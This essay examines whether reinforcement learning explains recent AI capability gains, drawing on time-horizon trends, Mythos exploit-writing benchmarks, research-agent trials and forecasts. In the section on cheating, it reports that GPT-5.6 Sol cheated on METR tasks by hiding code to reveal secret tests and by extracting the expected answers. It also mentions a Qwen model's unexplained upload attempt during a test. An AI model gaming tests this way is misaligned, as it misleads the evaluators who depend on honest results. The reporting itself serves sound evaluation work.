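By this rough estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's. The 80% horizon hardly changed, as Naam says. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extrapolate the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. Still, this pattern would make sense if agents began to complete more of the long tasks but kept failing many short ones for reasons unrelated to length.

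OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Staff may have given the agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's comparison is therefore strong evidence that a long METR horizon does not translate directly into reliable work at a company, but weaker evidence that progress on real tasks has been slow.

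The METR report from November shows a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

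General scores don't predict success at real work very well either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Models have improved more clearly at repairing programs, which can take hundreds of actions, than at evaluating arguments, which can take a single answer. A likely reason is that a program can check a repair. These results therefore suggest a divergence between tasks that can be checked automatically and tasks that can't, rather than between agentic and non-agentic tasks. Automatic checks make a task suitable for both RLVR and benchmarks, so gains from RL should appear mostly on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks already measure. But the same pattern would appear if developers had chosen their non-RL training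 data to suit those benchmarks.

### Why the trends cannot isolate RL

Each new frontier model differs from the last in several ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. Faster progress also doesn't have to mean more RL. METR concluded that most of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from using AI in research, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Better research could have improved every stage of training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the underlying index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement.

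Models also spend more computation on each task than they used to. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what they can do without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes on a suite of 43 benchmarks, and these no-reasoning horizons have doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's horizons, which allow both reasoning and tools, doubled almost twice as fast over roughly the same period. RL teaching models to use long reasoning well could explain the difference, but so could the longer reasoning itself, better tools and the different tasks.

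METR chooses a harness for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR adjusted its usual harness for o1. Some of the growth in time horizons may therefore come from changes in the harness software rather than in the models.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. Epoch keeps adding benchmarks to the ECI and refits all the scores each time.

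Finally, a model can pass a test without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

When an agent cheats on a task, METR can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times, solves it honestly twice, cheats three times and fails once. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 67% if the cheating attempts are left out. Across many long tasks, this choice moves the whole fitted curve, so METR did not regard its horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. RL may make the problem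 worse, because a reward for passing the tests also reinforces any trick that passes them.

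## Individual cases: skills that appeared without being trained for, and skills that did not appear

An average over many benchmarks can hide a skill that appears suddenly, so individual cases might show effects of RL that the trends miss. The best-documented candidate is the computer-security skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Largely because of this skill, Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software.

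### A skill that Anthropic says it did not train for

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model can both find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and write exploits (programs that use those flaws). They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to do this, and that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

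The evidence that the skill exists is strong. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 when the researchers repeated the experiment. They also ran the models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst failure on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got further, while Mythos reached the fifth, complete control of the program, ten times.

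More than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found in real software were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could check little of that work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one of them, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take humans about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

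In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished the exercise in 6 of 10 runs and a second exercise, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first exercise in 3 of 10 runs. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI doesn't claim that the results would hold against well-defended systems.

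AISI found that agents kept improving on tasks that test one security skill at a time, and improved more on the long exercise. Both kinds of task require agents to act in an environment, so the difference in improvement is between short and long agentic tasks rather than between agentic and non-agentic ones.

### Ahead of trend in one half of the skill

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into an index built like the ECI. On this index, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos was therefore fairly clearly ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead over GPT-5.5 is less clear.

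Epoch AI saw no clear jump in the ability to find vulnerabilities. The best models have already nearly solved every suitable benchmark, so the evidence comes from practice. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, which Epoch AI puts at more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

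Two pieces of evidence support this explanation, but both have weaknesses. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program without help. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. The library's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos worked better than earlier tools, and Epoch AI infers that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. But several AI scanners had reportedly checked curl before Mythos did, and if few flaws remained, even a far better model would have found almost nothing.

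The general trend shows no comparable break. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has kept rising in a straight line, and seven months of that growth is about eight points. This looks like a modest benchmark divergence, with exploit writing moving ahead while general capability stayed on trend. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos's general gains were above the company's previous trend, with a leap in many areas besides security. Part of the jump in security therefore probably came from broader improvement, and the part specific to security may be smaller than seven months.

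### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

A news report, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Carlini and colleagues made. A developer can leave exploit writing out of its goals and still train a model on a lot of security work, because ordinary programming includes it. Public code contains thousands of fixes for security flaws, often with a description of what was wrong. Anthropic says the training data for Mythos included text from the public internet, private datasets and material generated by other models, but it doesn't list what any of them contained.

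Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. To repair a flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it could fail, run the program and check the guess. Writing an exploit involves much of the same work. If Anthropic trained the model on software repair, as most developers now do, it trained a skill closely related to exploitation. Anthropic may still not have targeted exploitation, but the ability would be much less surprising than the box riding in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which was unlike anything the agents were directly rewarded for.

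The researchers had Mythos search for flaws that nobody had reported before, so it can't have memorised the answers. This shows that the model can apply the skill to new programs, but it could have learned the skill by practising on thousands of old ones.

The skill was also probably not new in 2026. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, points to a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, compared with almost none for GPT-3.5. Those vulnerabilities were already known, which makes the task easier than the one given to Mythos. The study is still a precedent for a large jump in a security score between two models, and RL on long agentic tasks is an unlikely explanation for that jump because OpenAI released GPT-4 well before its first reasoning model.

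### Finishing a chain without learning a new step

The 32-step exercise shows how a model could be the first to finish a task without being able to do anything its predecessor couldn't. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability and that a run ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps then determines the step accuracy, which in turn gives the chance of finishing:

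| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed (measured) | 16 | 22 |
| Step accuracy this implies | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Chance of finishing this implies | 21% | 46% |
| Runs finished (measured) | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Halving the error rate per step is enough to explain both averages and is roughly consistent with the finished runs. A model with a 21% chance of finishing each run would fail all ten about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6 might have finished the exercise if AISI had given it ten more runs.

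This calculation simplifies the real exercise, in which some steps are harder than others and an agent can retry after a failure until it runs out of tokens. AISI found that scores were still rising at its limit of 100 million tokens per run, so some runs may have ended because the budget was too small. The first version of Mythos got stuck in one part of the second exercise, which suggests an obstacle there rather than an accumulation of small errors.

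Tests that grade each stage separately can better distinguish between these explanations. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two such benchmarks, both built mainly by university researchers. ExploitGym contains 898 known vulnerabilities and gives the agent two hours for each. Mythos succeeded on 157 of them and Opus 4.6 on 15. That is a tenfold increase, but the older model already had some of the skill. Its two successes in the Firefox experiment also show that the skill was rare rather than absent. If "several hundred" attempts means 300, Opus 4.6 would at that rate have had about a 35% chance of at least one success in 64 tries.

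ExploitBench divides the work on 41 vulnerabilities in a browser component into 16 separately checked abilities. All the models could trigger the flaws, and models since Opus 4.6 could make some progress beyond that. Only Mythos could reliably pass the next barrier, which it did for more than half of the vulnerabilities. It went on to gain full control in 21 of the 41 cases. With the same harness, every other model failed to do so in all of its roughly 246 attempts (six per vulnerability), which puts its average success rate below about 1.2%. This looks more like the case of a model that handles nine kinds of step and always fails the tenth, because small, even improvements at every stage would not produce such a sharp divide at one of them.

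Even here, Mythos was not the only model to reach full control, since another model did so on two vulnerabilities when it ran in a proprietary harness. The ExploitBench result is the best evidence in this case for capability expansion, but it compares two finished models, Mythos and Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 is not the base model that Anthropic trained with RL to produce Mythos.

### The missing comparison

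Anthropic says only that Mythos went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining. It gives no security scores from before and after RL and no figure for how much RL contributed.

The closest thing to such a comparison is between the two versions of Mythos that outsiders tested. According to Epoch AI, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in security and the later one was much stronger, so something in the training between them considerably improved exploit writing. In AISI's exercise, the early version finished 3 runs and the later one finished 6. That difference alone could be chance (p ≈ 0.37), but the later version also completed the second exercise. Late training of an already usable model often consists of fine-tuning and RL, so RL could plausibly have contributed to the improvement. Neither Epoch nor AISI reports what the training was.

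GPT-5.5's results make it harder to attribute Mythos's performance to something unique to Anthropic. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* argues that the two models were tied in AISI's early tests. If two companies reached similar results within a few weeks, they probably did so for similar reasons, such as larger models and more training on code. Both companies also use RL, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.

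### Research agents that did the engineering but not the research

The opposite case would be a skill that failed to appear although related skills did. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables no longer resemble its training data.

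The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the web, but it couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

The agent did all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the harness, a longer deadline and a request for clearer writing. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. But reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

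The agent's first ideas were reasonable, and the reviewers noted that these resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The agent then discarded them after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never changed direction again, and wrote a paper arguing that no solution of this kind existed. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

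A second agent, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. So the system could identify the main weaknesses in a separate review, but the research agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of starting again. A short test of reviewing would therefore overestimate what this agent can do over six days, whereas RL might produce agents whose long-task abilities short benchmarks underestimate. However, both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewing agent recognises quality or rejects everything.

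These failures also point to a limit on the error recovery that Zhu and colleagues observed after RL, in environments that soon showed whether a correction had worked. The research agent made local repairs of this kind throughout, but it never abandoned a whole approach. Recognizing that an approach has failed takes judgement, and the benefit of starting again comes days later.

The result fits the divide in frontier scores between tasks a program can check and tasks that need judgement, but it doesn't show that RLVR is the reason. The experiment covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed, which may have encouraged negative results. The harness also crashed and reset 14 times in one run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues disclose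 that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

When the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, most of the same failures appeared, so they were not peculiar to one model or harness. GPT-5.6 Sol did find a real dataset, whereas the agent in the first run had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. It managed its money differently but no better, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

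Kirgis and colleagues cite two other cases that follow the same division. In an earlier experiment, a similar agent running on Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself. In Epoch's board-game test, models didn't improve over 30 trials even when they could keep notes. Building an app is a long task too, so length alone doesn't explain which cases succeed.

### Existence and cause

One verified success is enough to show that a skill exists. Mythos finished AISI's exercise, and that remains true whatever one concludes about trends or training data. Two rejected papers can't establish that a skill is absent, because an attempt with a third question, a better harness or a newer model might succeed. METR, for example, has already rated newer models higher on designing evaluations.

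Neither kind of case shows what caused the result. The Mythos results could have come from a larger base model, security work in the pretraining data, RL on software repair, a bigger token budget, or some combination of these. The cause of unexpected behaviour that isn't a skill can be just as unclear. *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that a Qwen model tried to upload a file during a routine test run by Cohere, which said that nobody outside the lab that trained the model could tell why.

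## What the evidence means for forecasts of AI capability

A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what caused it, as long as the causes continue at the same rate. RL makes that assumption risky because developers increased their spending on it very quickly from a low starting point. If RL on long tasks is about to get much better, capability could jump above the trend. If RL keeps improving as it has, the steeper trend since 2024 should continue. If developers run out of cheap ways to scale it up, progress could slow to the pre-2024 trend.

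METR's time horizons measure performance on long tasks directly, so their trend already includes whatever RL has added to agents so far, even if short benchmarks did not show it. Forecasts based on maths scores are more likely to leave out those gains. For forecasters who use time horizons, the open question is whether the next round of RL will add more than previous rounds did.

### The case for a jump

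In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare current RL with language models before GPT-3, when developers had to fine-tune a model for each task. They think RL on a few narrow environments produces skills that generalise poorly, and that training on thousands of diverse environments should produce agents that adapt quickly to new tasks. They run a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

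They estimate how much training material this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person six years of continuous work at five minutes each. An RL run as large as a frontier model's pretraining would use about a thousand times as much compute as R1's, and so would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if the number of attempts per task stayed the same. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the figure at around 10,000 years of work, similar to the labour that went into Windows Server 2008.

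Nobody could write enough training tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which an agent gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build one that behaves identically. The agent's program can be checked against the original. Such tasks would reward noticing earlier mistakes and working accurately for a long time, skills that short benchmarks don't test. Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests are still hard to write, and that copying software is not typical engineering work.

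Two other proponents, Kourabi and Patel (2026), write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains are coming from increasing RL compute. Their best example is OpenAI, which they say used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, better pretraining can't explain the progress between those models. But the later models also reason for longer before answering, so the example doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from the extra computation used for each answer.

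### Greenblatt's reply

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered this kind of argument in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). He agrees that better environments will matter a great deal, but thinks such improvements are already part of the trend. On his account, a smooth trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Progress would slow without new advances, so developers need better environments just to keep progress on trend.

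Greenblatt considers the objection that companies only recently began to take environments seriously. He replies that the people and money they now put into environments would otherwise have gone into something nearly as useful. Another objection is that companies have been botching their largest training runs and will soon stop. He doubts that fixing this could be worth more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, or about half a year of progress. Some people also expected a great deal from the methods behind OpenAI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but he guessed that these would add less than three months of progress in agentic software work.

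The most ambitious objection is that AI systems will soon build their own training environments without human labour, so that each advance helps produce the next. One commenter on the essay thought this was a plausible route to self-improvement. Greenblatt expects the effect to grow gradually, because AI systems can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. He guesses that engineers take a few days to build a good new class of environments, so an agent would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build one alone. In September 2025 he thought that was about three years away.

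Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive breaks in the trend in about 20 years: large-scale deep learning, starting with the image classifier AlexNet in 2012, and perhaps the scaling-up of generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. That is one per decade, although he would accept rates from one every 20 years to one every seven. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next three years is about 26%, or 14% to 35% across his range of rates. At these rates, a jump is unlikely in any given year but too likely over the rest of the decade for planners to ignore.

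Even if he is right that every advance is already part of the trend, a forecaster still has to choose which trend to use, and the candidates differ by more than a factor of two.

### What happened next

A month earlier, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt had forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years. At the start of 2025 he had thought that rapidly expanding RL might bring agents to an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached about three hours. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

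A forecast that time horizons would double every 170 days was too slow. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of three hours, it gives about 15 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reported horizon of about a work week implies a doubling roughly every 105 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes another trend-based forecast that was too low, a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which its author had already raised from just under 20 because recent progress looked faster.

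But there was no obvious jump either. Greenblatt later put the doubling time during 2025 at about 3.5 months, or roughly 105 days. The general ECI trend also continued at about its earlier rate, and the clearest gain above trend was in one domain, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits. So far, the evidence supports Greenblatt's argument against a jump better than it supports the number he gave.

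A break does seem to have occurred earlier, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later data. For the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, though several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well.

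The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL may not have targeted such conditions, but notes that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Several other changes arrived along with the extra RL, so the difference between WeirdML and the other measures doesn't isolate RL's effect either.

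### What changed Greenblatt's mind

By April 2026, Greenblatt expected much faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reports giving an agent two software projects that he thought would take a person between three and 30 years. With one or two hours of initial guidance, the agent completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low. On an AI research task that depended more on good ideas, it made between a few days and a little over a week of progress.

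Greenblatt now thinks horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas are around 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had expected them to be about four times as long. He explains that an agent can write its own tests and keep improving the program until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Zhu and colleagues measured similar error recovery after RL, on a much smaller scale. Error recovery is also a reason to expect later doublings of the horizon to come faster, because an agent that repaired every mistake could complete tasks of any length.

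However, he doesn't credit all of this to RL. Tasks that a program can check are easier to train on, but they also let a finished agent check its own work. He sees a gap between tasks the agent can check itself and tasks only a developer can check, and a much smaller gap between tasks only a developer can check and tasks nobody can easily check. If that impression is right, much of the advantage on checkable tasks comes from feedback during the task. He also expected AI progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025 largely because of more training compute, most of it probably for pretraining. His change of view therefore only partly supports the people who predicted a jump from RL.

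### Are trained-in skills a warning sign?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of the RL newsletter) draws the opposite lesson from the rush to build environments. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observes that companies are paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need a special training phase for every program they might use. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not imminent if they won't.

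Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that most jobs contain many such small tasks, which change from day to day. He argues that training a model for each task would cost more than it saved.

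One objection to Patel's argument is that teaching a model a common tool once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but says people who make this objection underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Purchases of training environments are also weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company would buy them even if skills transferred fairly well, as long as direct practice made its agents more reliable at work customers pay for. His argument concerns replacing whole jobs, so it doesn't rule out rapid progress on software tasks.

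Barnett and colleagues agree with Patel that current RL generalises poorly, but the two sides disagree about whether thousands of environments would change that. The transfer experiments so far don't settle the question, because they usually found small gains outside the training environment and most runs used only one or a few environments. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that a senior employee at an AI company has become less optimistic. He had thought that training on checkable problems might carry over to tasks that are hard to check, but considered this basically ruled out after seeing the reasoning models. This is one person's impression, and it predates most 2026 models.

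### Returns to more RL compute

Pretraining has well-known curves that relate compute to performance. Patel complains that people use the prestige of these curves to justify optimism about RLVR, which has no comparable public trend. He cites Toby Ord's attempt to piece one together from OpenAI's charts of performance on the AIME mathematics competition.

In the chart for o1, 100 times more RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more compute spent on answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of four in the first case (from 1:2 to 2:1) and 16 in the second (from 1:4 to 4:1). Matching the second gain would therefore take two 100-fold increases in RL compute, or 10,000 times more in total. Ord combined this with rough estimates of how answering compute compares with pretraining, and concluded that a gain the size of a GPT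 generation would need about a million times more RL compute.

RL has been worthwhile despite this because it started as a very small share of training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Ten times more RL would have raised the total by about a third. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total to 5.5 times what it was. On this reasoning, RL compute can't keep growing fast for long.

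Khatri and colleagues also provide a public trend of the kind Patel says is missing, though only for single answers. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how quickly it approaches the ceiling. With B = 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at 100 times. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and correctly predicted the second half.

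Changing the training recipe can raise the ceiling on RL performance. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed early learning but also raised it, and a larger model surpassed a smaller model's final performance using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. A long trend could therefore consist of many short S-curves, each flattening as developers move to a better recipe. Greenblatt describes progress in a similar way.

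Early results from RL training may not show how close performance is to its ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted 200 steps of RL with both an S-curve, which levels off, and a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while a run on mathematics and coding levelled off. Their predictions held up well for mathematics and much less well for coding and planning.

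Almost none of this evidence concerns agents. Ord's main charts show results on a maths exam. Khatri and colleagues trained on maths and some code and left agentic RL to future work, and Cheng and colleagues also trained on single answers. Ord also noted that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on SWE-bench. This fits his estimate if GPT-5 had ten times more RL, but OpenAI hasn't published how much RL it used.

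The limited evidence on agents leaves both possibilities open. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that, in RL generally, longer tasks change the coefficient of the scaling curve but not its exponent. Longer tasks would then need more training by a constant factor, but returns would not fall off any faster. However, the 2023 finding predates current language-model agents. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to plan trips. Going from 3 to 7 billion added 15.8 percentage points with one reward design and 7.1 with another, so the paper calls the base model a primary bottleneck. If this also holds for much larger models, progress on agents will still depend on pretraining.

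### How the choice of trend sets the date

In METR's table of January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is 31 times as long, and since 2 to the power of 4.97 is about 31, the horizon has to double 4.97 times. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the date:

| Data METR fitted | Doubling time | Predicted horizon in early September 2026 | Reaches 167 hours |
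|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours | July 2028 |

All three forecasts use the same starting model, tasks and kind of curve, but the choice of which years to fit moves the milestone's date by 17 months. METR's later correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, delays it by one to two months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay it more than the correction does. If the 80% horizon stays at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the milestone comes two doublings later, between August 2027 and August 2029.

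Forecasters who start the trend in 2024 assume that whatever sped up progress around the arrival of reasoning models will continue, while those who start in 2019 treat the faster progress of the last two years as temporary. Astra's reported work week is much closer to the fast trend than to the others, so the slow trend looks like a poor guide to 2026. It could still be a good guide to 2028 if RL compute grows more slowly.

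The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* considers that possibility. If RL scaling caused the speed-up, it could probably continue for little more than another year. But two years of doublings every 3.5 months, instead of every seven, would leave horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, and a return to the old rate would not undo that gain. A working month is about two doublings from Astra's 40 hours. Even if the doubling time immediately returned to 196 days, agents would reach a working month around October 2027, nine months earlier than on the slow line in the table.

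### How forecasters updated in 2026

Greenblatt's estimates show how much a careful forecaster's views can change in a short time. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. In August 2025, after GPT-5, he lowered this to 15%. By April 2026, he had raised it to just under 30%. He calls his numbers unstable. In the title of a later post, included in a reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he says he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive.

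The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the automation of AI research, uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, close to the middle of the table (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At that rate, starting from Opus 4.5, agents would reach a time horizon of one working month between July and October 2027. In August 2025, Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that horizons would double twice as fast as Greenblatt's 170-day rate because longer tasks become progressively easier to master, while Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. The observed doubling time of about 105 days is nearer to Kokotajlo's faster scenario, but it doesn't show that the speedup happened for the reason he gave.

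Broader panels give much later dates for a much harder milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that this had happened. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

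These forecasts contradict each other less than their dates suggest. An agent could complete month-long software projects in 2027 and still fail at many occupations in 2040 if skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to work that requires judgement. Forecasters disagree more about how much of that skill will carry over than about the exact doubling time.

### Which indicators to watch

Agents' scores on environments that a developer kept out of training would be the most useful guide to a jump in capability. If these scores rise steadily as the number of training environments grows, Barnett and colleagues are probably right that variety produces general skill. If agents improve only on the kinds of task they practised, progress will depend on how fast companies can build environments, as Patel expects. Outsiders can approximate this test with new benchmarks, but only in the first weeks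 after a benchmark is released, before developers can train on similar tasks.

Curves of agentic performance against RL compute would show whether returns are falling. One score from before RL and one from after can't show whether performance had levelled off or was still improving when training stopped. RL's share of total training compute also matters, because once it is large, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

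For long tasks, forecasters should look at how scores grow over many hours as well as at early scores. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed two benchmarks on which agents keep improving a solution. Agents with similar early scores on the same kind of task could differ in how much they gained later, and starting performance and later growth were associated with different capabilities. A short trial could therefore rank two agents as equal when one is much better suited to a week of work.

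The 80% horizon deserves more attention than the 50% horizon, since few employers can use an agent that fails half the time. Success rates on real work are better evidence still, provided companies also report how the mix of tasks changes. Greenblatt estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite, and saw no sign in April that this gap was growing quickly. If the gap grows, benchmark trends will increasingly overstate what agents can do at work.

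Forecasters also need measures of judgement, such as METR's ratings of how well models design evaluations. Greenblatt thinks judgement improves substantially more slowly than general agentic ability, and mostly through pretraining or RL in the same field. If judgement improved rapidly in fields without much RL, that would be a better reason to shorten forecasts for AI research as a whole than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks that a program can check.
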